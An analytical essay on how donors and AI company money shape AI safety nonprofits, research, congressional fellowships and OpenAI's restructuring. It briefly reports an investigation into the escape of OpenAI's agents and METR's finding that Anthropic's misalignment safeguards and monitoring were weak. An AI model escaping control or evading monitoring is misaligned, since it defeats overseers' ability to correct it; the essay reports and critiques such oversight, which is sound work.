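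W. E. B. Du Bois, who edited the NAACP's magazine, preferred block grants that Black organisations could spend without supervision by white board members. Such grants would have let the NAACP decide whether to work on lynching or schools, but the Fund could still have given its money to a different group. Unrestricted grants therefore do more to prevent groups from censoring themselves than to prevent donors from choosing groups they agree with. The Forge, a publication for organisers, adds that movement leaders eventually learned to take money while advancing their own priorities, and to walk away from funders once their organisations were strong enough.

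### Forest certification

Donors can also build an alternative to law and attract a movement to it. The sociologist Tim Bartley studied one such alternative, forest certification, in *How Foundations Shape Social Movements* (2007). Auditors check how a company manages its forests, and timber from the forests that pass can carry a label. The best-known scheme, the Forest Stewardship Council, began in 1993, a year after governments at the Rio Earth Summit failed to agree on a binding forest treaty.

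Bartley found that a group of American foundations coordinated their grants to build forest certification into a field with its own certifiers, promoters and supporters among environmental groups. The foundations didn't have to persuade anyone to give up on law, because environmental groups joined in where they saw funding and progress. Radical groups also played a part by picketing shops that sold wood from old forests, and certification gave those shops something to agree to. Bartley therefore thinks the usual picture of foundations buying off moderates and denying money to radicals is too simple.

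Certification may have weakened the demand for a treaty, but the treaty talks had failed before certification began. Certification also did not prevent the United States from banning trade in illegally logged timber in 2008, or the European Union from adopting a similar law in 2010. Both laws were narrower than the certification label, since a company can log a forest legally and still manage it badly.

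AI safety has a similar field of nonprofits that test models and review companies' safety claims, mostly with the companies' consent. Anthropic's voluntary safety policy, revised in February 2026, recommends that leading developers have independent bodies review their claims. If this work satisfies the people who would otherwise campaign for mandatory testing, it takes the place of a law. But a testing law would need experienced testers and reliable methods, and donors are paying for both.

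### Donations and comments on federal rules

Historical cases can't show how often a grant changes what a nonprofit says. The best statistical evidence comes from *Hall of Mirrors* (Bertrand, Bombardini and colleagues, 2021), which uses the public comments that US agencies must invite and consider before finalising most rules. It matches comments from 2003 to 2016 with the tax records of foundations linked to large companies. The resulting data cover 892 companies that commented on rules and about 11,000 nonprofits that both commented and received a grant from one of the foundations.

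The study recorded, for each company, nonprofit and year, whether the company had recently donated to the nonprofit and whether both had commented on the same rule. An oil company naturally gives to groups that care about energy, so the study compared each pair with itself in other years. A donation in the same year or the year before was associated with a 76 percent increase in the chance that both would comment on the same rule, from about 1 in 570 to about 1 in 325. With stricter controls, the increase was 46 percent. Donations made the year after the comments showed no such link.

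They then measured whether the two comments resembled each other. A program turned each comment into a list of numbers based on the words in it, with more weight on words that few other comments used. The method, latent semantic analysis, also takes account of which words tend to appear together, so two comments can count as similar without sharing the same vocabulary. If *a* and *b* are the two lists, their similarity is the cosine of the angle between them:

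*similarity = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)*

The similarity score is 1 if the lists point in the same direction and 0 if they have nothing in common. After a donation, the nonprofit's comment was 6.1 percent of a standard deviation closer to the company's than usual for that pair. The shift is small, and the estimate is imprecise.

Two comments can also use the same words to argue opposite sides, so the researchers counted negative words to check whether grantees were disagreeing with their donors. They found no link between donations and how closely the comments matched in tone, so grantees were not systematically using similar language to contradict their donors. The test also doesn't show that grantees moved closer to their donors' positions.

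The agencies seemed to notice the grantees' comments. When a company's recent grantee had commented on the same rule, the agency's discussion of the final rule was closer to the company's own comment by 16 percent of a standard deviation. In these cases, agencies that regularly name commenters also cited the company about a third more often. The researchers did not measure changes to the rules themselves.

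Bertrand and colleagues offer two explanations, which roughly correspond to self-censorship and selection. Grantees may be "for sale", changing their comments in return for money. Or companies may give to nonprofits that already agree with them at the time, so the grant only helps the nonprofit to speak. The second explanation requires companies to time their grants very precisely, because the comments of the same company and nonprofit become more similar after a grant, but the researchers can't rule it out. Under either explanation, regulators who don't know about the grant will mistake the nonprofit's comment for an independent opinion.

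Two case studies give more direct evidence. Save the Children campaigned for taxes on sugary drinks in several American states and cities, received more than $5 million from Coca-Cola and PepsiCo in 2009, and dropped the campaign in 2010. The coal company Peabody stopped giving to the St. Louis branch of the NAACP after the branch criticised coal to the Environmental Protection Agency. By the NAACP's account, Peabody said, "We only give money to our friends." Other nonprofits that Peabody funded would have understood that criticising coal could end their funding too.

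The study is a loose guide to AI. It leaves out companies' direct gifts and their executives' personal gifts, which the researchers could not trace, and much AI money comes in these forms. The study also found that nonprofits focused on research or policy submit more comments than others but may be harder to sway with a donation. The evidence that they are harder to sway is only marginally significant, but it is mildly reassuring about AI safety groups, many of which do research or policy work. However, probably few of the nonprofits in the study depended on one donor as heavily as some AI safety groups depend on Coefficient Giving.

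Chicago Booth, the business school where Bertrand teaches, quotes the researchers as calling such grants "virtually undetectable" by citizens and civil servants without detailed data. Nonprofits could guard against this by publishing their donors and the terms of each grant, and by naming the relevant donors whenever they comment on a rule. A regulator could then give the comment less weight. Disclosure does little about self-censorship, though, because no grant contract would mention a demand the nonprofit itself chose not to make.

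### Which AI safety groups get funded

The civil rights movement existed before foundations took an interest in it. In AI safety, a few donors have funded many of the groups since the field was small, so they had no mass movement to moderate and more influence over which groups existed at all. Without these donors, there would almost certainly be fewer people asking for AI laws, so in that sense their money supports demand for regulation. But the laws those people ask for tend to be ones the donors find sensible.

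Transformer raises a related worry, that many of the people who monitor Anthropic share a worldview with its employees. If so, a donor has no need to influence them. Transformer expects the employees' donations to favour groups that test models, study how to control them or write practical policy proposals. It expects little to go to PauseAI or the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which both want to halt development of the most powerful AI, but also little to groups that want less regulation.

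Holly Elmore, the executive director of PauseAI US, has publicly accused Coefficient Giving of refusing to fund her group "because they serve Anthropic's interests". Coefficient's personal and financial ties to Anthropic make the suspicion understandable, but a funder with no such ties might also turn the group down because it thought a pause was a bad idea or that protests don't work. If Coefficient did refuse for the reason Elmore gives, its decision has limited the group's size, but the group still campaigns for a pause.

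It may matter more from now on that some groups outgrow others. Suppose one group asks for mandatory testing, another asks for limits on development, and each employs 10 people. If the testing group grows by 40 percent a year for five years and the other doesn't grow at all, the testing group will employ 54 people. The share of staff who ask for limits on development will have fallen from half to 16 percent, even though nobody has changed their mind and more people are asking for a law. The growth displaces the stronger demand only if the bigger group takes up attention, recruits or meetings with legislators that the smaller one would otherwise have had. By Haines's reasoning, the smaller group could also help the bigger one, if legislators meet the moderates because the radicals alarm them.

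### Refusing company money

A nonprofit that reviews AI companies can protect its independence by refusing their money. METR, which tests whether AI models have dangerous abilities, told Transformer in March 2026 that it takes nothing from AI companies, their executives or people it works with directly on major decisions about risk. As worded, this would allow gifts from ordinary employees, but METR said it had been much stricter in practice and had turned down donations to protect its impartiality.

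Other groups have looser rules. Epoch AI, which tracks AI's capabilities, accepts money from large AI companies. OpenAI paid for FrontierMath, Epoch's test of advanced mathematics. In January 2025 one of Epoch's leaders admitted that the contract had kept Epoch from revealing OpenAI's role until about the time OpenAI announced its own model's score on the test. The Center for AI Safety, FAR AI and MIRI had no published policy on donations from employees of leading AI companies as of March 2026.

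Anthropic's safety policy requires outside reviewers to have no financial interest in the company. Holden Karnofsky, who led work on the policy's new version, has acknowledged that Anthropic's employees could become major donors to the kinds of nonprofits that might do the reviewing. A reviewer with no Anthropic shares could therefore still hope for gifts from people who own them.

METR's review of Anthropic's risk report, published in October 2026, shows that a group without company money can be blunt. Anthropic had claimed that, as of July 2026, its models posed a low risk of causing a catastrophe through misalignment (pursuing aims their makers did not intend). METR's best guess was that the claim was right, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough, rather than because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out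 misalignment" and doubted that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

This verdict was awkward for Anthropic, which was about to sell shares to the public. METR's funding rule makes the verdict easier to believe, including the half that favours Anthropic, though the same staff might have written the same review with Anthropic's money.

METR also depends on companies for evidence. Some of its criticism drew on examples that Anthropic left out of the public version of its report, which led METR to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anthropic can't cut METR's budget, but a company that dislikes a review can share less next time. A law that gave outside reviewers a right to such evidence would fix this problem, which funding rules can't solve.

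Groups with closer financial ties to Anthropic's circle would be a harder test. Redwood Research, a Coefficient grantee, investigated the escape of OpenAI's agents, but OpenAI is Anthropic's main rival and had asked for the investigation. Transformer is a better example because it gets most of its money from Coefficient, yet it printed Elmore's accusation against Coefficient and warned about the influence of Anthropic money, disclosing its own funding in the same article. Its publisher, the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, refuses money from leading AI companies and, for now, from their employees.

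So self-censorship is not universal, but nobody knows how common it is, because a group that cuts a paragraph before publication has no reason to announce it. Elmore complains about not receiving a grant, and Transformer's article mentions nobody who lost one for criticising Anthropic, the way the St. Louis NAACP lost its grant from Peabody. That may mean donors tolerate criticism, or that grantees have not tested whether they do.

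### Growing on Anthropic money

Pollard reported in November 2026 that nonprofits were preparing to expand because they expected money from Anthropic's stock market listing. Expansion can make a group more cautious even before the money arrives. A group with 10 staff and a budget of $2 million from various sources can risk offending Anthropic's employees. If it grows to 40 staff and $8 million, with the extra $6 million coming from those employees, 30 people could lose their jobs if it offends them.

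When the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed in 2022, AI safety groups that had counted on its charitable Future Fund lost promised grants or faced demands to return money. Jeff Kaufman, who runs a project at the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, told Transformer that Anthropic donations would be safer, because nobody could claw back gifts of legitimately earned shares even if the AI industry crashed. But a crash would still wipe out gifts that had not yet been made, which is how the Garland Fund's $100,000 promise to the NAACP shrank.

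The usual remedy for dependence on a donor is to have many, because a group can then do without any one of them. This works less well if the donors are alike. A thousand Anthropic employees work for the same company, own its shares and may use the same few advisers, so a group that wanted to be independent would have to count them as one donor.

The same goes for caps on how much of a budget may come from one source. A group that raises $1 million elsewhere and limits combined donations from Anthropic's staff to 20 percent of its income can accept only $250,000 from them. Few groups will want to turn down money above that limit when their field is growing fast, and less scrupulous groups may outgrow those that do.

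Unrestricted grants that last several years give a group time to take unpopular positions. A three-year grant protects the group well in the first year but poorly in the third, when it has to ask for a renewal. Donors can also back out, as Ford did with INCITE!, so the grant has to be irrevocable, ideally because the donor pays the full amount at the start.

Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues (2026) interviewed 14 specialists in AI and intelligence work for *Signals in the Noise*. They concluded that sustained funding from outside the industry would do more than any other structural change to help groups that would watch for AI systems operating outside human control. They think philanthropy could provide the initial funding, though much of the new philanthropic money comes from AI shares.

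An endowment comes closest to solving the problem, because a donor who has handed over the capital can no longer withhold funding. A group would need roughly $160 million to $200 million to spend $8 million a year indefinitely. Few donors could have given that much until recently, but any of Anthropic's founders now could, on paper. The group would have to sell any AI shares it was given. Once endowed, it would no longer need to convince anyone that its work was worth paying for, which is Reich's complaint about foundations.

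## Paying for the research and staff that policymakers rely on

Legislators who want to regulate AI usually have to rely on others to learn what it can do. Donors and companies pay for many of the studies legislators read, some of the experts who testify, and some of the aides who work on bills. Their money can therefore change an AI law without changing what the public or any campaign group asks for.

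### The comparison with tobacco companies

In 1954 American cigarette makers, facing new evidence that smoking causes lung cancer, published "A Frank Statement to Cigarette Smokers" in more than 400 newspapers. They promised to cooperate with the people who protect public health, and they set up a body to fund independent scientists. By 1986 it claimed to have spent more than $130 million and produced nearly 2,600 papers. Most of the money went to research unrelated to the health effects of tobacco. The people who chose the projects, usually lawyers, rejected any that acknowledged smoking was dangerous and looked for ones that blamed lung cancer on something else, such as keeping pet birds.

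In *The Grey Hoodie Project*, Abdalla and Abdalla (2020) compare this history with the behaviour of large technology companies. They argue that both industries began to fund academics when public opinion turned against them and new laws seemed likely. To see how common this funding was, they looked up 267 computer science professors at MIT, Stanford, Berkeley and the University of Toronto.

| Research money from a large technology company, at any point in the professor's career | All professors | Professors with a paper on AI ethics |
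|---|---|---|
| Yes | 77 | 19 |
| No | 72 | 14 |
| Unknown | 118 | 16 |
| "Yes" as a share of known cases | 52% | 58% |
| "Yes" as a share of everyone | 29% | 39% |

Abdalla and Abdalla emphasise the higher percentages, which exclude everyone whose funding they couldn't determine. The true share could be well below 52 percent if professors with company grants are more likely to list their funding. The gap between ethics researchers and the rest is too small to mean much with only 33 known cases. Including doctoral funding and past jobs, even internships, raises the share to 97 percent of the ethics researchers with known histories.

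These figures show contact with companies, but they don't show that the companies influenced research. Abdalla and Abdalla say they can't prove any intent to do so, because even the tobacco companies' motives became known only when lawsuits forced the release of internal documents. They think funding can sway research without such intent, since professors who need grants will drift towards questions that funders like. They also concede that technology has probably done society more good than harm, and that its harms are harder to trace than deaths from smoking. They kept the tobacco analogy partly for its shock value, because colleagues who read early drafts couldn't see how funding might sway research. The analogy may persuade readers, but their disgust at cigarette makers isn't evidence about the effects of Google's funding.

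The comparison is weaker still for AI philanthropy. Tobacco companies paid to create doubt about whether their product was dangerous, whereas many AI safety donors pay for research into how AI could cause a catastrophe. If that research is biased, it may exaggerate the danger or draw attention to the wrong danger.

### Which AI papers researchers cite

Companies fund a small but widely cited share of AI research. In *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact*, Gnewuch, Wahle and colleagues (2025) used the acknowledgements in 49,811 papers from ten leading AI conferences to identify who funded the research. Companies funded about 10 percent of the papers published from 2018 to 2022. The median company-funded paper had 86 citations, compared with 44 for papers with other funding and 10 for papers with no named funder.

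They also measured whether AI researchers cite a group of papers more than its size would predict:

*citation preference ratio = citations to the group ÷ (all citations × the group's share of papers)*

By 2021, company-funded papers' share of citations had surpassed their share of all papers.

The citation comparison by Gnewuch and colleagues is less convincing. They report that 12 percent of company-funded papers were highly cited, against 4 percent of papers with other funding and 2 percent of those with no funding. They calculated these percentages by dividing each group's h5-index, the largest number h for which h papers have at least h citations each, by its number of papers. The index was 570 for the 4,801 company-funded papers and 893 for the 25,190 papers with other funding. The percentages aren't comparable because a company-funded paper needed only 570 citations to count as highly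 cited, while a paper with other funding needed 893.

They also call company-funded research insular because its papers cite each other disproportionately, but papers in the other two funding groups did so even more. The correlation between funding type and citations was only 0.133, so funding type explains less than 2 percent of the variation, not the 13.3 percent they give.

Companies may fund researchers who are already prominent, or pay for tools that researchers have to cite, such as Meta's programming library PyTorch. The data also end in 2022, and legislators don't choose advisers based on citation counts.

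### Influence without fraud

Social media research offers evidence closer to policy. Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues (2025), in *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research*, explain how technology companies can distort scientific knowledge about their products without faking results. A company can publish welcome internal findings and keep the rest secret. It can also seek out and fund scientists whose methods already produce welcome answers, without interfering in their work. Those scientists then publish more, win promotion and review other people's papers. Drug companies once did this in heart research by funding scientists whose methods tended to show that drugs for irregular heartbeats were safe.

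Even the choice of statistical standard can affect which findings count as significant. When Meta's researchers studied how Facebook benefits well-being, they accepted results with a p-value below 0.1, meaning that chance alone would produce such a result less than 10 percent of the time. Meta and outside academics used a stricter standard to study possible harm to the 2020 US election. They found that leaving the platform reduced votes for Donald Trump by 2.6 percent, with a p-value of 0.015. After they corrected for the many effects they had tested, the p-value rose to 0.076 and they treated the result as not significant, though it would still have met the standard Meta used for benefits. The correction was good practice, but Meta should not have used a looser standard to study benefits.

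Companies also decide who can study them. X, formerly Twitter, told some researchers to delete the data they had collected or pay $42,000 a month. Bak-Coleman and colleagues would still let researchers work with companies, because some questions can't be answered without a company's data. They want independent ethics boards to approve company experiments, journals to punish authors who hide their ties to companies, and governments to give researchers a right to company data, as the European Union has begun to do.

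In *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research*, Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues (2026) examined 295 papers in *Science*, *Nature*, *PNAS* and related journals. In 49 percent, at least one author had recently worked for, worked with or taken money from Meta, Google, Microsoft or X, but only 20 percent of the papers disclosed such a tie. Papers with ties received about twice as much attention on average as those without, and policy documents cited them more often.

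The ties also varied by topic. They were unusually common in research on misinformation, much of which tests why people share false headlines, and rare in research on how platforms and networks behave. A legislator who reads mainly about careless users may fund media literacy classes rather than regulate platform design. This pattern is some of the best evidence that company money accompanies research that makes regulation look less necessary, but it doesn't show that the money caused the pattern, since companies may have more useful data on some topics than others.

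### Research before and after release

AI companies' own research has a similar imbalance. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) compared five companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, with six American universities. It found 1,178 papers on safety and reliability among 9,439 on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025. The companies increasingly concentrated on testing models and on alignment (making models behave as intended), work that mostly happens before release. Research on bias came mainly from universities.

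Strauss and colleagues then searched for papers on risks that appear once people use a system, such as bad medical advice, misinformation and manipulation. Such papers made up 4 percent of the companies' generative AI papers and 6 percent of the universities'. The companies had 8 papers on misinformation, compared with 53 from the universities.

The small gap between 4 and 6 percent suggests that commercial interest is only part of the explanation. Companies have a reason to avoid studying harms that could lead to lawsuits, and they hold most of the records of how people use their models. But academics face practical obstacles. In *Studying People to Study AI*, Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues (2026) surveyed 93 researchers in AI safety and ethics, who named a lack of time, money and participants as the main barriers to research on people. Technical researchers also tended to value such research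 less. Strauss and colleagues searched for set words in titles and abstracts, which probably missed some relevant papers.

Their funding came partly from the Omidyar Network, which co-leads Humanity AI and shares their interest in AI's everyday effects. This doesn't make their counts wrong, but it shows that donors outside the AI industry also pay for research that suits their own priorities.

Strauss and colleagues want companies to open their usage records to approved researchers and auditors, and regulators to be able to demand more. Such access might also give universities a clearer role. Chesterman and Loy (2026) argue in *Research Integrity and Academic Authority in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* that universities can't compete with company laboratories at the frontier and should concentrate on checking what others claim to have discovered. Universities would need access to the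 companies' evidence to do much of this checking.

### Technical tests and structural questions

Some critics think that the whole technical safety agenda draws attention away from questions about market power, liability and labour. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap!*, call a version of this the distraction argument, which says that money, talent and attention spent on unlikely catastrophes can't be used to help people whom AI is already harming. They contrast it with a scoping argument, which says that calls for justice or inclusion are often too vague for an engineer to act on.

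Researchers in AI safety and AI ethics mostly work separately. Roytburg and Miller examined 6,442 papers from 12 conferences and found that 83 percent of collaborations stayed within one field. Individual researchers were somewhat less divided, since about half of those with two or more papers had used terms from both fields.

Technical research has supplied parts of binding laws. Before the EU passed its AI Act, researchers at think tanks and AI companies had proposed using the amount of computation used to train a model as a rough sign of danger. The Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations, and requires the developer to test it and reduce the risks. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 set a threshold of 10²⁶ for reporting to the government, but President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Without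 a threshold like these, legislators who want mandatory testing have to cover every model or let officials choose which ones to cover.

Research on present harms can also produce measurable rules, which partly answers the scoping argument. New York City requires employers who use automated hiring tools to have them audited for bias. The auditor compares the rates at which a tool selects different groups. If it selects 50 percent of men and 35 percent of women, the ratio for women is 0.7. American employment regulators have used this kind of comparison since the 1970s, before AI ethics became a field. But the city sets no minimum ratio, so the law is closer to a disclosure requirement than an approval process.

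Technical work supports some AI laws more than others. Mandatory testing and approval before release can hardly function without it. It also helps with liability, because a court can more easily find a company careless if the company didn't run a reliable test that existed. But it contributes little to deciding whether a few companies should control most of the world's computing power, or who should pay workers who lose their jobs. A donor who funds only tests will therefore strengthen the demand for testing and liability laws, but not for laws on these other issues. Most AI safety donors would probably not have paid for antitrust research anyway, so the neglected demands are more likely to lose attention than money.

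The people who develop the tests may also have a commercial interest in them. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda that recommends auditing standards for AI companies, has three authors from Irregular, a company that sells such audits. They disclose that their proposals could expand Irregular's market, so in this case a commercial interest favours regulation. Companies also help review what governments read about AI's risks. The reviewers of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* came from 18 companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, and about 30 civil-society organisations. Reviewing lets the industry object to a draft but doesn't give it the power to write one.

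### The Horizon fellowships

The most disputed case of donors paying for expertise involves staff. In October 2023 Politico reported in *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* that a nonprofit, the Horizon Institute for Public Service, was paying more than a dozen AI fellows in Congress, federal agencies and think tanks. A 1970 law lets nonprofits cover such salaries. Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) had effectively created Horizon in 2022 and set aside nearly $3 million for the first fellows.

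Senators Martin Heinrich, Mike Rounds and Todd Young, who led the majority leader's work on AI legislation, each had a Horizon fellow working on AI or biosecurity. So did Richard Blumenthal, who had recently proposed requiring companies to have a licence to develop advanced AI. His fellow had come to Congress directly from OpenAI.

The critics mainly feared that a focus on long-term risk would divert Congress from more immediate rules that would restrain technology companies. Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, expected talk of extinction to steer lawmakers away from bias, misinformation, copyright and privacy. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, explained why Congress might not address both: "There's a sense that we get one shot". Raji also feared that experts funded by Open Philanthropy would help to bring in licensing, which would entrench OpenAI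 and Anthropic. Buffett's theory fits the fear of diversion but not the complaint about licensing, which was that a billionaire's money had too much influence in favour of strict law. If the critics were right about both, the same fellowships supported the demand for approval before release while displacing demand for rules on present harms.

Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, said the AI industry was "inserting its staffers into Congress" and called this a conflict of interest. His description oversimplifies the arrangement, because the money came mostly from a Facebook fortune, and Horizon, not an AI company, paid the fellows. But Dustin Moskovitz, Open Philanthropy's main funder, had also invested in Anthropic, and a fellow who came straight from OpenAI had close ties to the industry.

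Remco Zwetsloot, Horizon's director, replied that the programme pursued no particular policies, didn't screen applicants for their beliefs about long-term risk and didn't direct fellows to particular offices. But Open Philanthropy wrote in a 2022 document that the fellowship would consider people who shared the funder's interest in catastrophic risks, though candidates need not hold any particular worldview.

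Mike Levine, Open Philanthropy's spokesperson, said the organisation had played no active part in choosing, training or placing fellows. He denied that it acted for financial gain, and Moskovitz promised to put any return from Anthropic back into philanthropy. Levine also argued that rules for the most advanced models would burden OpenAI and Anthropic more than their smaller rivals, though several experts disputed this. The two companies disagreed about licensing, which OpenAI's Sam Altman had urged Congress to adopt and Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark had publicly opposed.

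Politico's report doesn't show that a fellow changed a bill. Heinrich's office said that the senator decides his own policy and that senior staff supervise the fellow. Blumenthal's office wouldn't say whether its fellow was working on the licensing plan, which Congress has not enacted.

### What has happened since 2023

Horizon grew, and criticism of it extended to export controls, which limit sales of advanced chips to China. According to the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*, Horizon has placed nine fellows in Republican offices in Congress and six in Democratic ones. Some have stayed on as regular government employees. Senator Jim Banks, one of the Republican hosts, introduced a bill in August 2025 to give American customers priority over foreign ones for the best AI chips. The Senate added it to its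 version of the annual defence bill. Banks's office didn't answer when the Washington Examiner asked whether its fellow had helped shape the chip proposal.

Horizon again said that it takes no policy positions and that the host offices decide what fellows do. Some fellows have published essays against heavy regulation and against predictions of an AI apocalypse, so they don't all promote the same view. But a fellowship can have an effect without imposing a view, because an office with an AI specialist will probably do more about AI than one without.

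The think tank RAND provides clearer evidence that donor-funded work has informed binding rules. It received more than $15 million from Open Philanthropy in 2023 for work on AI and biosecurity. That October, its chief executive, Jason Matheny, told staff that RAND's analyses had "informed new export controls" and a forthcoming White House action on AI. He had an interest in claiming credit, and analyses can inform a rule without causing it. RAND says its guidelines prevent funders from influencing its conclusions, but a funder can still decide which subjects RAND has the money to study.

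Horizon's recorded funding now comes from more sources. Grantable's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, a compilation of tax filings, lists about $30.1 million in grants from 2022 to 2024. Good Ventures, Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation, gave 39 percent. About 59 percent came through organisations that host donor-advised funds, so the public can't tell how many people gave it, or whether any of them own shares in AI companies.

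This support has also become politically riskier. *How 'Effective Altruism' went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Forlini, 2026) describes the Trump administration's attacks on the effective altruism movement for promoting AI "doom", which critics regard as a distraction from the public's growing concern. Opponents of an AI law can now attack its supporters' funder instead of the law, so donations that pay for good advice may also make it easier to dismiss.

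Supporters and critics of the fellowships agree that one reason they exist is that Congress has too few experts of its own. Zwetsloot told Politico that he hoped programmes like his would one day be unnecessary. *What Congress Actually Needs to Do About AI* (Moran, 2026), published in The American Prospect in September, argued for public money and called for Congress to rebuild the technology office it lost in 1995. A month later, *Rep. Nathaniel Moran is hiring a dedicated AI staffer* (Irwin, 2026) reported that no member of the House of Representatives appeared to directly employ anyone who worked only on AI. Representative Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, was about to become the first. In other offices, the person who handles AI also handles several other subjects, unless the office has a fellow whose salary someone else pays.

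## Charitable promises in dealings with government

A politician can benefit from a donation without receiving any of the money. When a company pays for a youth centre, the local member of Congress can speak at the opening and mention the centre in the next election campaign. That member may then be friendlier to the company when a bill affects its business. Such donations can weaken regulation even if public demand for regulation stays the same.

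### Grants and committee seats

Bertrand, Bombardini and colleagues (2020), in *Tax-Exempt Lobbying*, tested whether American companies give this way. In one of their examples, the Walmart Foundation gave $6,000 in 2010 to a charity named after Joe Baca, a California congressman on the House Financial Services Committee. Walmart was fighting Visa and Mastercard over card fees at the time.

One small gift is weak evidence, so the economists matched the grants of 324 corporate foundations from 1998 to 2014 with congressional districts. For each company and district, they counted how many of the company's main lobbying issues fell under the district representative's committees. If the representative joined the Financial Services Committee, the count would rise for a bank but probably not for a timber company.

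Banks may give heavily in New York because their employees live there, and New York's representatives may want seats on the committee that oversees banks for much the same reason. To rule this out, the study compared each foundation's giving in a district with its giving there at other times, adjusting for changes in all the foundations' giving in that district and in each foundation's total giving. Foundations still gave more in a district when its representative gained a relevant seat. The link remained when the study held each company's lobbying interests fixed, so that only politicians' moves between committees could change the number of relevant seats.

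Departures from Congress provided a separate test, because a departing representative's replacement is junior and usually has less valuable committee seats. Around the time a representative left, foundations' giving in the district fell by about 5 percent and companies' campaign contributions there fell by about 27 percent. Both recovered as the replacement gained seniority.

Charities with a personal link to Congress, through a politician on the board or in a similar role, received grants from about five of the foundations on average, compared with 0.08 for other charities. Politicians tend to join large and well-known charities, but the gap barely narrowed after adjusting for size, location and field.

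To estimate how much corporate giving is political, the economists compared it with money from political action committees (PACs), through which companies fund candidates. They assumed that PAC money is entirely political. If charitable giving were too, it should respond just as strongly to committee seats. In the strictest test, a 1 percent rise in the number of relevant issues went with a 0.637 percent rise in PAC money but only a 0.040 percent rise in charitable giving:

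*political share of giving = 0.040 ÷ 0.637 = 6.3 percent*

That share of the $18 billion that American companies gave to charity in 2014 is about $1.13 billion, or 2.5 times what their PACs gave to candidates in that election cycle. The estimate depends heavily on its assumptions. Under a less strict test, the political share is 15.9 percent. The estimate also assumes that a committee seat makes PAC money and charity more useful by the same proportion. If the effect on PAC money were twice as large, the political share would be 12.6 percent. The $1.13 billion also includes companies' direct gifts, which the researchers couldn't trace.

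On the central estimate, nearly 94 percent of corporate giving has no such political motive. The study doesn't measure whether politicians did anything in return. But the public can't tell which grants are politically motivated, and taxpayers subsidise both kinds. Bertrand and her co-authors warn that tighter rules on campaign money and lobbying may push companies to seek influence through charitable giving, which is less visible.

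Politically motivated giving also seems to depend on the type of charity. The link with committee seats was strongest for education and social services, whose work many voters notice, and there was no clear link for health, the arts or the environment. An AI company that wanted to please local politicians would therefore do better to fund after-school clubs than cancer research.

### OpenAI's attempt to leave nonprofit control

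In OpenAI's case, the officials were deciding how much of a company a charity should keep. OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit laboratory and in 2019 set up a for-profit business under the nonprofit's control. The nonprofit then did much less itself, and its expenses fell from $51 million in 2018 to $3.3 million in 2019 (Beaty, 2026, *OpenAI Foundation pledges $1 billion to mitigate some of the jobs*). But its board could still dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman, and briefly did so in late 2023.

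OpenAI then looked for a structure that would weaken or end the nonprofit's control. This required the attention of the attorneys general of California, where the company has its headquarters, and Delaware, where it is incorporated, because both states supervise charities. Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, began a review on 9 October 2024 (WGMD, *DE Attorney General Kathy Jennings Completes Review of OpenAI Recapitalization*). Under Delaware law, the attorney general represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries, which for OpenAI meant all of humanity. Jennings hired outside lawyers and an investment bank to examine the deal.

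In California, nonprofits, civil rights groups, unions and foundations formed a coalition called Eyes on OpenAI, which had more than 60 members by January 2026. The coalition wanted OpenAI's charitable assets to have protection similar to what the state required when nonprofit health insurers became for-profit companies in the 1990s. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Why the $130 Billion OpenAI Foundation Has Other Nonprofits on Edge* (2026) describes this precedent. The state made the insurers preserve their charitable assets, and the money went to new foundations, such as the California Endowment, whose boards were independent of the insurers.

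On 9 April 2025 a group of nonprofits, labour leaders and foundations petitioned California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, to step in. In early May OpenAI announced that its nonprofit would stay in control after all. OpenAI's *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025), sent to Bonta on 15 May, still said the critics held "serious misconceptions" about its charitable focus.

OpenAI was also reviving its charitable work. That spring it appointed a temporary commission to advise on its giving, with members including Robert Ross, who had helped create the California Endowment, and the labour organiser Dolores Huerta. The commission held forums across California and recommended a fund for community groups, which OpenAI set up with $50 million. OpenAI may have done this to soften Bonta's position, or because it had made few grants for years and needed advice. No public evidence shows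 which motive mattered more.

### The October 2025 settlement

Bonta's office signed an agreement with OpenAI on 27 October 2025, and Jennings announced the end of Delaware's review the next day. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) opens by praising OpenAI's jobs and its contribution to the state's economy, and says OpenAI looks forward to bringing "meaningful benefits to the state" through what could become one of the world's largest nonprofits. The promise of charity was therefore part of the official case for the deal, but the memorandum's terms set no amount or timetable for giving.

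| Subject | What the California agreement requires | What OpenAI can still decide |
|---|---|---|
| Control | The nonprofit appoints the company's directors and can remove them while it holds a special class of shares | Whether the nonprofit ever gives up those shares |
| Safety decisions | The company's directors may consider only the mission, not shareholders' profits, on safety and security | Much of what counts as a safety or security matter |
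| Model releases | The nonprofit's safety committee can halt a release, even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it | When to use the power |
| Separate boards | Within a year, a second nonprofit director must sit only on the nonprofit's board | Whom to choose |
| Openness | The company must report publicly on its mission at least once a year | Most of what the report contains |
| Major changes | The nonprofit must give the state 21 days' notice before agreeing to a change of control or mission | Whether to propose a change |
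| Donations | The nonprofit must pursue its charitable purpose | How much to give, when and to whom |

These terms are much firmer than a pledge because a San Francisco court can settle disputes over them and neither side can end the agreement alone. But the only parties are OpenAI and the attorney general, so if OpenAI breaks a term, Eyes on OpenAI has to persuade an official to act.

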